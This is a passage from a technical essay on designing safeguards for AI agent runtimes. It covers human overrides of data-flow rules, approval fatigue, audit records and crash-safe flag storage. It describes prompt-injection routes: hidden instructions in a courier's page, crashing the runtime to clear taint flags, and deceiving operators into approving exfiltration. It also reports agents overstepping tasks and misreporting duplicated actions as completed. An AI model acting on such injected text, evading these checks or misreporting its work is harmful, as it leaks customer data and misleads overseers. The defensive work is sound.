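    "rule": "external-send-flagged"
  },
  "flags_before": {"untrusted_content": true, "private_data": true},
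  "flags_after": {"untrusted_content": true, "private_data": true},
  "reason": {
    "code": "COURIER_NEEDS_CONTACT",
    "text": "Courier must phone the customer to rebook delivery"
  },
  "shown": {
    "screen_sha256": "c77a…",
    "opened_at": "2026-12-01T10:44:10Z",
    "answered_at": "2026-12-01T10:44:52Z"
  },
  "scope": {"kind": "one_action", "arguments_sha256": "5d0c…", "uses": 1},
  "expires_at": "2026-12-01T10:57:00Z"
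}
```

The flags are the same before and after, which shows that the operator waived a rule without lowering any flags. The screen's hash identifies a saved copy of what the operator saw, and the two timestamps show that the screen was open for 42 seconds. That doesn't prove the operator read the email, but if the screen had been open for only two seconds, that would have been good evidence that they hadn't.

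A complete account of an override also includes whether anyone used it and how a later reviewer judged it. Neither is known when the runtime writes record 19, so each needs a separate record that points back to that one. The first shows whether the release was used, expired or withdrawn. The second gives the name and judgement of the reviewer, who should be someone other than the operator. If reviewers find that nearly all overrides of a rule were justified, the rule is probably too broad.

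The IETF draft by Sharif covers much less. Its optional `human_override` object has the same three fields as in the March version, and other records can hold a few related facts.

| Override record | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|
| Person | `operator_id`, preferably a pseudonym or a role |
| Reason | `reason`, as free text |
| Action concerned | `original_action` |
| Rule waived | Optional policy reference in a decision record |
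| What the person saw | Optional hash in an escalation record |
| Flags before and after | No field |
| Scope and expiry | No field |
| Whether used | No field |
| Later review | No field |

The third field, `original_action`, is a poor fit for this kind of override. Sharif defines it as what the agent would have done without the person's intervention, which makes sense when a person stops or corrects an agent. In the running example, the runtime had already denied the email, so it would not have been sent without the operator. A reader who found the email in this field might well conclude that the operator had blocked it.

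Recording a role instead of a name also causes trouble if ten people share the role, because the log doesn't show which of them overrode the flag. A pseudonym for each person is better, provided that the company stores the list matching pseudonyms to names separately from the log.

*Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026) lists eleven documents, including Sharif's draft, that reserve a place for human authorisation without defining what belongs there. It proposes that a record should count as evidence of approval only if it contains the approver's signature or the hash of a separate signed approval, and the approval is for the same action. An action with no recorded approval counts as unapproved. Schrock's company has its own approval format to put in that place, but the requirements are sensible whichever format a company uses.

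A valid signature identifies only the key that was used, so a colleague sitting at the operator's desk could have signed the override. Zagarella (2026), in *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records*, points out that current records identify a key, an account or a program, and that no standard element shows that a verified person was present. A hardware key that requires a fingerprint narrows this gap.

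### Whether an override is a hole

An attacker who can't get past the rule can try to deceive the operator instead. Suppose the running example is a theft and `claims@courier-desk.example` is the thief's address. The operator sees a reasonable request to rebook a delivery and approves it. Every detail of the release matches, so the email goes to the thief exactly as the operator approved it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the "human weak link" among its security principles because a person may approve a request without understanding it. The paper connects this weakness to two of the eleven attacks it analyses. Costa and colleagues warn that approval prompts lead to fatigue and to social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates a person.

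The objection is correct that a one-time release doesn't stop this attack, but it does limit the loss to one email. Without an override, the operator could still copy the text into an ordinary mail program and send it from there, with no check of the payload and no record of the decision. For an action like this one, a narrow, recorded override is therefore safer than none. This argument doesn't apply to actions the operator couldn't perform alone, such as exporting the whole customer database, so it is reasonable to have no override for those.

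A company can also limit what an operator may approve. In APPA, the company sets each approver's mandate in advance, and the model can't change it. The operator's mandate could cover sending one customer's contact details to an address on the company's list of couriers. A thief who convinced the operator would still get nothing, because the thief's address isn't on the list. In Agent libOS, each destination has a maximum sensitivity, and an action can also require a minimum level of trust in its data, a requirement that no release can waive. Kravchenko and colleagues report no successful attacks in 1,320 test episodes with APPA's protections on, but they leave approval fatigue to future work, so the result doesn't cover mistakes by tired employees.

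A fixed rule can replace the person in routine cases. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back a risky action until it has seen the whole workflow, then releases it only if the task requires the action and the target is authorised. The model's explanations can't clear a label. The system would send the support agent's email to a listed courier without anyone's approval, but hold back the one to the thief. An attacker can't get these actions approved by persuading a person, but the system still relies on language models to interpret the workflow. Across four benchmarks, it reduced the average success rate of attacks from 69.3% to 12.7% and wrongly blocked between 4.6% and 7.2% of harmless tasks. With a stronger jailbreak added, 32.3% of attacks succeeded.

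Overrides that affect more than one action should have stricter controls than a one-time release, because persuading one person could be enough to let every later email through. A company could let the operator on duty waive a rule for one action, reserve relabelling for an administrator, and require two people to approve a policy change. Schrock's format supports two-person approval and requires the approvals to come from different people, since one person may hold two keys.

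## Evidence on how often people override safeguards

A one-time release limits the damage from a mistaken approval to one email, but the rule protects no one if the operator approves every request. Overrides should therefore be rare, but they often aren't in hospitals, where staff have had similar ways to override safeguards for at least twenty years.

### Emergency access to hospital records

Many hospital record systems have a "break-glass" function that lets a doctor or nurse open a record the access rules would normally withhold, and logs the access. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the access logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on such exceptions. They concluded that staff used them too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework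 for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves to open records, and had opened about half of 100,000 patients' records this way.

The staff may have had legitimate reasons for overriding the controls. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access control at a Norwegian hospital, explains that strict rules are hard to write because treatment is unpredictable and crosses departments. He surveyed users and administrators and found that they still needed to use exceptions extensively to keep patients safe. Hystad notes that hospitals allow access when it is unclear whether they should, while most safety-critical systems deny it. A late email to a courier does far less harm than a missing allergy warning, so the support agent's company has less reason to accept a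 hospital's override rate.

Australia's national system, My Health Record, had a much lower rate. Patients can restrict their records with an access code, which a clinic can override in an emergency. The Australian National Audit Office reported in 2019 that monthly overrides rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, about 0.1% of all accesses. But the patient had set restrictions in only 8.2% of cases, so staff mostly used the emergency override on records that didn't require it. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that people use the override properly.

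Clinics often didn't know they were using emergency access. OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, a 2024 assessment by Australia's privacy regulator, counted 6,557 uses in 2022. The regulator surveyed 300 general practices and pharmacies with uses recorded in the central log that year. Of the 222 that answered the question about their use, 145 (65%) reported none. Nearly every clinic that kept its own log had missed some cases, so the central log was the only reliable record.

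### Drug alerts and browser warnings

Doctors dismiss most of the warnings that prescribing software gives them about allergies, high doses and dangerous drug combinations. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found override rates of 49% to 96%. According to the review, many overrides are justified, for example when the doctor already knows about the interaction and is monitoring the patient. A 90% override rate could therefore result from doctors ignoring useful warnings or from software producing unnecessary ones.

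The design of a browser warning affects how often people override it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. When the browser couldn't verify a site's security certificate, Chrome users continued to the site about 70% of the time and Firefox users about 33%. Firefox required more steps to continue, but design can't explain the whole gap, because Firefox also remembered exceptions and so showed fewer repeat warnings. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt et al., 2015) better isolated the effect of design in an experiment. The researchers redesigned Chrome's warning to make the safe choice more prominent, and nearly 30% more users turned back. They also wanted the warning to help people understand the threat, but reported failing at this.

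An approval screen for the support agent could copy the prominent safe choice, but a better screen won't help an operator who has stopped reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research on security warnings also found that repeated exposure reduces attention.

### Approval prompts in AI agents

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reported 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything.

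These are approval rates, not override rates. Claude Code prompts users to approve routine commands that no rule has flagged, whereas the support agent's operator sees an email only after a rule has denied it. A 97% approval rate would be much more worrying in the operator's case.

Surveys suggest that many developers know they don't read permission requests closely. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% of these said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

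Experience also changes how people supervise agents. New users let Claude Code approve every action in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Some of them have probably moved from checking each action to monitoring the overall work. That may be reasonable for code, since developers can usually restore an earlier version, but nobody can recall an email once its recipient has read it.

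### What a high approval rate shows

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject those 100 and approve the other 99%. A reviewer who approves 97% rejects 300 requests, which could include all of the dangerous ones or none.

Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous command by planting one in the sessions of 1,053 paid professional testers, who were working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers on real projects may do better. Anthropic also had a product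 to justify, but an effect this large is hard to dismiss.

People did rather better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve or deny every action allowed 94% of the required ones but only 40% of the extra ones. They could often tell the difference, perhaps because the session was short and the prompts described each action in plain language.

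Another group in the same study first wrote standing rules for categories such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still required a prompt. This group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the extra actions it was asked about. The groups aren't directly comparable, because these participants saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask". Some of the extra actions were also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the result suggests that fewer prompts may not make people more careful.

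The support agent's company could run its own tests by having the approval screen occasionally show a fake request to send customer data to an invented address. The enforcement point would never send the data, even if an operator approved the request. The share of fake requests that operators reject measures their attention much better than the approval rate does. The audit trail has to mark each fake request as a test, or an investigator may later mistake it for an attempted theft.

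### The cost of reviewing overrides

Reviewers can check overrides afterwards only if there are few of them. Suppose the company's runtimes check 10,000 calls a day and a reviewer spends five minutes on each override, enough time to open the approval, the email and the saved web page.

| Overrides as a share of checked calls | Overrides a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
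| 0.4% | 40 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50 minutes |
| 0.05% | 5 | 25 minutes |

Reviewing overrides is a full-time job at an override rate of 1%, but a supervisor can do it in a morning at 0.05%. This difference is easy to underestimate because 1% already sounds low, and a company might well be pleased with it.

*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated the auditing of access exceptions and found that a large hospital couldn't feasibly audit them all, and that checking even a few per cent would be a very large job. Hystad found that the exceptions produced long logs that nobody followed up systematically.

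Reviewing a random sample takes less time but misses many improper overrides. With 100 overrides a day, reviewing 10% takes 50 minutes a day. If one override a week is improper, the chance that the sample misses all four in four weeks is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A company that can't review every override should at least review all the riskiest ones, such as those that send data to a new address, and sample the rest.

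The share of checked calls that operators override determines their workload, but the share of denials they override is a better measure of the rule. Suppose the enforcement point denies 110 of the 10,000 calls and operators override 100 of those denials. They have overridden 1% of calls but 91% of denials. A rule that operators override this often is either wrong or no longer enforced.

### Finding the rule to fix

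When overrides are frequent, the remedy is usually a better rule. The override records and the later reviews can show which one. A week at the company might look like this, with 50,000 checked calls and 500 overrides:

| Rule | Denials | Overrides | Overrides that reviewers found justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| External email from a flagged session | 520 | 470 | 465 |
| Refund after reading untrusted content | 140 | 12 | 11 |
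| Attachment to a new address | 25 | 18 | 4 |

The email rule causes nearly all the work, and nearly all of its overrides are justified. The company groups those 470 by reason and recipient, and finds that 450 were for sending a customer's contact details to a courier on its approved list. An exception for exactly that case would leave about 50 overrides a week, or 10 a day, and cut the daily review from over eight hours to 50 minutes.

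The attachment rule, by contrast, produces few overrides, but most are unjustified, so the company should keep the rule as it is and restrict who may approve overrides. Ranking rules by their number of overrides would put this one near the bottom, even though it is the rule where customers' data is most at risk.

The runtime shouldn't make such exceptions automatically. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. An attacker could also get a few harmless emails to an address approved, then use the automatic exception to send the customer list there. A person should write the exception from the justified cases and check whether it would have allowed any of the actions whose denials operators upheld.

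Rostad and Edsberg recommended using hospital logs in a similar way. The informative reasons in the log gave them starting points for access rules that would make the exceptions unnecessary. The hospital simulation predicted that basing access on decisions about a patient's care, instead of only on job roles, would probably reduce the problem. However, Hystad later studied a hospital with decision-based access and still found extensive use of exceptions. He didn't measure whether the number had fallen, so the new rules may have reduced it.

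### Exits that are too easy or too hard

Approving an email becomes a habit when it takes the operator one click. When approval requires a form and a two-hour wait, the operator will sooner or later send the text from an ordinary mail program instead, and the company won't learn that the rule was wrong.

Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. Also, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. Each prompt was easy to approve, but there were so many that people removed them. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

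The audit trail has different warning signs for each problem:

| Exit too easy | Exit too hard |
|---|---|
| Operators approve within two or three seconds | Denials with no approval request, followed by a similar email from an employee's own account |
| The same reason appears on hundreds of overrides | Operators ask for broad exceptions or for the rule to be switched off |
| Operators approve planted test requests | Messages on the mail server that match nothing in the runtime's log |

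The second column mostly depends on records outside the runtime. A log with very few overrides can mean that the rule is good or that everyone has found a way around it, so the company should compare it with the mail server's log before concluding that the rule is good.

Anthropic responded by automating many of the approvals in auto mode, which *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced as a preview in March. In this mode, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without a check. A separate model, called a classifier, judges whether shell commands and other riskier actions are safe. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, the runtime hands control back to the person. Auto mode also ignores the user's broadest standing rules, because commands that matched them would never reach the classifier.

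In an early evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from its employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, although with so few cases the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In the later experiment with planted commands, it blocked 89% of them. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

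For the support agent, a fixed rule or a classifier could similarly handle routine emails, leaving only the unusual ones to the operator. At 10,000 calls a day, even a 0.4% false alarm rate would wrongly block about 40 calls. The agent can often find another way to proceed after a false alarm, so not all 40 would need an override.

### Measures that keep overrides rare

Several measures can discourage careless overrides, but the evidence for some of them is thin.

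Requiring a typed reason works only if the reason is informative. In the hospital Rostad and Edsberg studied, staff often picked a predefined reason or typed something that explained nothing. These uninformative reasons and the size of the log made auditing for misuse infeasible. The support agent's approval screen should therefore ask for something a reviewer can check, such as the delivery ticket number, which takes no longer to type than a vague reason like "Needed for work".

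Neither Yan nor Anthropic tested adding a second approver. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch about 25%. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, because each may assume that the other has read the request. Adding a person to a classifier also helps little if the person is tired. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only six commands that the classifier had missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second approver makes most sense for rare decisions with large effects, such as a policy change, where both people have time to read the whole request.

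Expiry stops old exceptions from accumulating. The share of Claude Code users with a standing shell rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, and some of those rules have probably remained in place after the projects they were made for ended. But if an exception expires too soon, the operator has to approve the same thing repeatedly, which leads to fatigue. A release for one email can expire within minutes, while an exception for a courier could last as long as the courier's contract.

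Review after the fact is the measure whose failures are best documented. *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, Norwegian guidance for the health sector, requires staff to document why they used emergency access and the organisation to follow up every case as a departure from normal procedure. In Australia, the agency that runs My Health Record asked clinics to explain each emergency access in writing, but had no procedure for dealing with their answers. According to the Australian National Audit Office, some clinics never replied and some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law, but the agency had reported none of these cases to the privacy regulator.

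The clinics' own reviews were also weak. In the OAIC survey, 28% of respondents said they recorded each emergency access, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Of the 89 that had a written policy on keeping such records, almost half didn't keep them. The survey prompted some clinics to review their past use, and they found possible cases of inappropriate access that they had missed. For the support agent, each override should have a named reviewer and a review deadline. If nobody has reviewed the override by then, it should go to the reviewer's manager.

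## Saving state to disk and recovering after a crash

The rule that blocked the support agent's email depends on two flags. If the runtime keeps them only in memory, the crash in step 7 clears both. When the runtime restarts, it loads the chat history from disk and puts the customer's records and the courier's page back into the prompt, including any instructions hidden in the page. Because the flags are gone, the enforcement point allows the next email to any outside address.

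The restart has the same effect as an operator clearing both flags for the whole session, except that nobody decided to do it and there is no override record. Routine software updates also restart the process, so the flags can be lost without any fault. An attacker can also clear them on purpose by crashing the process, for example with an oversized attachment.

### How long a flag should last

Some products let a flag fade with time. grith's *Taint tracking* describes a filter that raises the risk score of a network call after the session has read a sensitive file. By default, an SSH key (a login credential for servers) adds five points, and that amount halves about every 60 seconds, to 1.25 points after two minutes and 0.16 after five. In the running example, the operator approved the email almost three minutes after the denial, which is enough time for most of such a score to fade. The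 key itself stays in the prompt, so an attacker could plant text on a web page instructing the agent to wait before sending it. grith also scans the content of outgoing calls, which could catch a copied key but might well miss a reworded customer record.

TapPass' *Session Governance* describes labels that persist for 30 minutes across the requests in a session. That is long enough for a quick chat, but an approval request that waits overnight would outlast the label.

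CLI Agent Harness' *The ZombieAgent Threat* describes flags that can be raised but not lowered during a session and have no time limit. They can miss attacks that carry over between sessions. For example, an agent reads a malicious file and writes a summary of it, including a hidden instruction, into its notes. The next day, the agent reads those notes in a new session with no flags raised. The developers plan to store the flag with the notes file so that reading it raises the flag again, but they haven't shipped this yet.

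For the support agent, a flag should last as long as the text that caused it can return to a prompt, either through a restart or through a case note that another session reads. That means saving flags with the session and with anything the agent writes. In Agent libOS, the research runtime by Zhang, stored objects and messages keep their labels, so a process that loads one inherits its labels. The drawback is that flags spread, so after a few months many of the company's case notes could count as untrusted, and false alarms would increase.

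### Getting a record onto the disk

When a program saves a flag to a file, the data first sits in the program's own buffer. A `write` call moves it to the page cache, memory where the operating system holds file contents, and returns success. The operating system copies the data to the drive later. Rebello, Patel and colleagues explain in *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?* that if a program needs the data on the drive immediately, it has to call `fsync`, which forces the data to the drive and waits for the write to finish.

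If the process crashes but the operating system keeps running, the page cache survives and the runtime loses only what was in its own buffer. A power cut also loses whatever the operating system hadn't yet written to disk. A team that tests recovery only by killing the process will therefore overestimate how durable its log is.

A crash can also leave a torn record, one that only partly reached the drive. Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues write in *Crash Consistency* that on some file systems, a crash during an append can leave garbage at the end of the file. The usual protection is to store each record with its length and a checksum, a short number computed from its bytes. On restart, the runtime recomputes the checksums. If the last one doesn't match, it keeps the damaged bytes for an investigator and continues from the last good record.

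A damaged record in the middle of the log, with good records after it, can be accidental. Rebello and colleagues found that when a single block fails to reach the drive and the program ignores the error and keeps appending, the file can end up with old contents in that block. A deliberate edit is another possible cause, though a careful attacker would recompute the checksum to match.

Appending works for the log, but a state file usually has to be replaced as a whole. Overwriting it in place risks a mixture of old and new contents, so the runtime should write a copy and then swap the names:

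```python
def save_state(folder, data):
    tmp = os.path.join(folder, "state.tmp")
    with open(tmp, "wb") as f:
        f.write(data)
        f.flush()              # program's buffer to operating system
        os.fsync(f.fileno())   # operating system to drive
    os.replace(tmp, os.path.join(folder, "state"))
    d = os.open(folder, os.O_RDONLY)
    os.fsync(d)                # make the new name durable
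    os.close(d)
```

Both syncs are necessary. File systems can reorder operations, so without the first sync the new name may reach the drive before the contents, and a power cut at that point would leave a broken state file. The name is stored in the directory, and syncing the file doesn't save the directory. Without the second sync, the old state file may reappear after a power cut, with the flags as they were before the courier's page.

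Experienced developers often make mistakes in code that saves state to disk. Pillai and colleagues found more than 30 crash vulnerabilities in 11 applications, seven of which could lose data. Their earlier paper, *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal* (2014), showed that the behaviour that affects crash recovery varies widely among six popular Linux file systems, so code that works on one may fail on another. Pillai and colleagues advise developers to use a library such as SQLite, a small database that runs inside the program. This is good advice for an agent runtime because one SQLite transaction can save an audit record, a flag and the status of an approval together, so that after a crash the database contains all three changes or none.

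### When fsync itself fails

Retrying a failed sync can lose data. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, handled failed syncs this way for 20 years, and Rebello and colleagues explain what went wrong. When a sync failed, for instance because of a faulty drive, Linux file systems marked the unsaved data as clean, meaning already saved. The second `fsync` found nothing left to write and reported success. PostgreSQL then deleted the part of its log that still contained the data.

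PostgreSQL's developers changed it to crash after a failed sync and rebuild its state from the log. MySQL's and MongoDB's developers made similar changes, according to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors*. Rebello and colleagues then tested five data storage programs, including PostgreSQL and SQLite, and found that none handled every failure correctly. Redis didn't check whether the sync had succeeded. The tests used a Linux kernel from 2019, and newer versions may behave differently. SQLite is still the sensible choice, but it doesn't remove the risk of a failing drive.

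An agent runtime should treat a failed sync as a lost record and stop running tools. Restarting the process isn't enough, because the new process may read the record from the page cache even if it never reached the drive. It is safer to write the recent records again to a new file, preferably on another drive.

### The order of writes for one tool call

Databases use a write-ahead log, in which they durably describe a change before making it. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, apply the idea to agents at Meta. Their runtime saves each intended action to a shared log, together with the votes of the components that check it, before executing it. For the support agent, one tool call would go as follows:

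1. The runtime appends the ruling and the `tool.started` record, which contains the exact request, and syncs the log.
2. It runs the tool.
3. It appends the `tool.finished` record and any flag changes, and syncs again.
4. It gives the result to the model.

If the runtime recorded an email only after sending it, a crash between the two steps could leave the customer with an email that isn't in the log. If the runtime writes the record first, the worst result is an entry for an email that never went out. An investigator can check that entry against the mail server, but would have no reason to look for an email that was never logged.

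Record 21 in the running example marks the start of the send, and record 22 would contain the outcome. The crash can happen at four different moments:

| Moment of the crash | Last record on disk | The email | What the runtime should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before record 21 is durable | 20, the ruling that allows it | Not sent | Send it, if the operator's release is still valid |
| After record 21, before the send | 21 | Not sent | Investigate |
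| After the send, before record 22 is durable | 21 | Sent, or on its way | Investigate |
| After record 22 is durable | 22 | Sent | Give the saved result to the model |

The log is identical in the middle two cases, so the runtime's records don't show whether the email went out. Zhang's runtime marks such an outcome as unknown. It never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a dead process as evidence that nothing happened. If the email belongs to a longer supervised task, the runtime holds that task for a person.

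### An email that may have been sent

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how agents deal with this uncertainty. The experiments simulated six services, including email, billing and ticketing, and injected faults such as a timeout on a request that had succeeded. The runtime didn't crash in these tests, but the agent faced the same question of whether to repeat an action.

When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the strongest models looked for the effect before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of cases. Two weaker models did so in 18%. When the first request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of cases, because their check was accurate when they made it but soon out of date. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 25%. Agents rarely noticed the mistake, and reported the task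 as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

Li proves that more careful checking can't solve this. Suppose the support agent's runtime restarts, searches the mail server and finds no email. Either the email never left, or it is in a queue and will go out later. Every search returns the same result in both situations until the delayed email appears. A runtime that always gets the email sent within some time T has to send it in the first situation, and since it can't distinguish the two, it also sends it in the second. If search results lag by λ, any delay longer than T + λ produces a duplicate.

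The proof does not rule out waiting as a solution if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With the fixed 90-second delay, waiting two minutes before checking handled 99% of episodes correctly. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour handled only 84% correctly, and the average episode took about 50 minutes.

A better remedy is usually an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to a request. If the runtime repeats the request with the same key, the service returns the original result instead of acting again. When Li gave every action in the simulation a key and changed nothing else, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates involved an agent that left out the key the first time or changed it for the retry.

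The runtime, not the model, should therefore create the key. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) let a small model, gpt-oss-20b, label its own operations in 17 recoveries. This did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave a repeated operation a new identifier. They also considered deriving the key from the content of the call. This could have blocked every harmful action in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, but it would also have matched actions that the task required in 30 episodes. Two identical calls can both be legitimate, for example when a customer asks for the same email again.

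The support agent's runtime can use the identifier of record 16, the model's original request, as the key. This works only if the runtime resumes that request from the log. If it asks the model to write the email again, the new request gets a new record and a new key.

Email is awkward because mail servers generally don't support idempotency keys. In Li's simulation, the mail service had no key, and its folder of sent messages lagged by two minutes. The support agent's runtime gives each email an identifier before dispatch, so after the crash it can search the mail server's log for it. If the email is there, the runtime records a success. If not, the runtime waits for any known maximum delay and searches again. If the email is still missing, the runtime records the outcome as unknown and asks the operator. The operator may prefer a possible duplicate to a missing delivery, but resending the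 email is a new decision that needs a new approval, because the one-time release counts as used.

Automatic retries can defeat these safeguards. Many network libraries silently repeat a request after a timeout, and in Li's tests these retries cut the share of episodes with exactly one effect from 72% to 50%. The runtime should turn off automatic retries for any action without a key.

The runtime can also reduce the number of actions at risk from a crash. *Cordon* (2026) delays irreversible effects until the runtime can check the task as a whole. A crash early in the task then leaves nothing to repair outside the runtime, but a crash while an email is being sent still leaves it unclear whether the email went out.

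A recovering agent can do other harm besides repeating actions. Trofimov and Novikov examined recorded runs in which a block of the agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. They estimate that about 25% of the recoveries did harm, with an uncertainty range of 16% to 34%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, and the others deleted a user's data or took a new, wrong action, such as ordering the wrong product. The estimate comes mostly from a simulated shopping service and older or smaller models, so current agents may do better. Still, a recovering agent should get no extra permissions to clean up after itself, and its calls should go through the enforcement point as usual.

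### Saving flags so that errors leave them raised

A crash can happen between any two writes, so the runtime should choose the order in which a crash does less damage. If it gives the courier's page to the model before saving the "untrusted content" flag, a crash in between can leave the page in the saved chat history with no flag. If it saves the flag first, a crash in between leaves a flag for a page the model never read. That may block a legitimate email, but an operator can fix it.

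The runtime should save a raised flag before the content reaches the model, but lowering a flag needs the reverse order, with the flag lowered only after the override record is durable. A crash between those two steps then leaves the flag raised, along with a record of the person's decision, which hadn't yet taken effect. If the runtime saved the lowered flag first, a crash could leave the flag down with no record of who lowered it.

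If the state file is missing or unreadable at startup, the runtime should rebuild the flags from the log. If it can't, it should treat every flag as raised.

Unknown outcomes need similar care, because some rules depend on what the agent has already done. In APPA, the design by Kravchenko and colleagues, only a confirmed success counts as a past action. That is cautious for a rule such as "issue a refund only after the return has been registered". But under a rule such as "send this email only if it hasn't gone out already", the email from step 6 would count as not sent, and the rule would allow a second one. For the support agent, an unknown outcome should count as a success or a failure, whichever makes the rule deny the action.

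### Checkpoints and replay

A runtime can recover its state by loading a checkpoint or by replaying the log. Replay starts from an empty session and applies each record in order. In the running example, record 10 raises the first flag and record 15 the second, so a replay of the 21 records ends with both flags raised. Replay is slower than loading a checkpoint, but it shows how the session reached its current state.

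Replay must read tool results from the log instead of running the tools again, which could send an email twice or fetch a page that has changed since the first run. Calling the model again is also unsafe, because it may return a different action for the same prompt, and the rebuilt state would then not match the original session.

Most runtimes would do best to combine the methods. The support agent's runtime could save a checkpoint every few steps, including the number of the last record it covers, and after a crash apply only the later records. It should sync the log before saving each checkpoint. Then, if the checkpoint covers record 21 but the log ends at record 19, the runtime can detect that records 20 and 21 have disappeared.

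Neither method restores the outside world. A checkpoint of the runtime doesn't include the services the agent has acted on. Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that techniques from older systems fit agents poorly because a database can use the known structure of its data to undo a change, while an agent may run arbitrary code that has no defined way to be undone. Their own runtime can use a model to inspect the environment and work out where an interrupted action stopped. In one test, an agent resumed a long file-checking job without repeating finished work, but they concede that this kind of recovery can't guarantee a clean state.

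The newest checkpoint isn't always the right one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically consistent checkpoint may contain a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions. Restoring an older checkpoint can bring back permissions that someone has since revoked, so when Zhang's runtime starts a new process from a checkpoint, it compares the saved permissions with the current ones and drops any that have expired or been revoked.

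### Agent frameworks in 2026

Most agent frameworks can now save and restore a session, but they save different things. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined twelve systems and described five of them in detail:

| System | What it saves | When it saves | How it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | After each step of the workflow | Runs all later steps again, including their tool calls |
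| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and agents' memory | After each task, by default | Skips completed tasks |
| Hermes | Project files | Before file changes and some destructive commands, if enabled | Restores files and undoes the latest turn of conversation |
| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Restores files, history or both |
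| E2B | Files and memory of the agent's sandbox, including running programs | When the developer requests it | Starts a new sandbox from the copy |

These copies may not include the flags. If the support agent ran on LangGraph but its gateway kept the flags in a separate process, LangGraph would restore the conversation without them. Cline's options create a similar problem, because a user can restore an earlier history but keep the current files, which may contain text from a web page that the history doesn't mention. After any partial restore, the runtime should keep every flag raised since the checkpoint.

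Durable-execution systems save the result of each operation as the program runs. On recovery, the program restarts from an earlier point, and the system supplies the saved results instead of repeating the operations. AWS's *Durable execution SDK* saves each step's result before the program continues. In LangGraph, a developer can get similar behaviour by wrapping each action in a "task", as LangChain's *Durable execution* explains. Without tasks, recovery reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, so a step that sends an email and then fails while updating a ticket will send the email again.

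Restate, which sells a durable execution system, argues in *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* that recovery should resume at the operation that failed instead of the nearest checkpoint. This avoids much repeated work, but it doesn't solve the problem of the support agent, which crashed after sending the email and before saving the result. LangChain says a task that started but didn't finish will run again, so it recommends using idempotency keys or checking for existing results.

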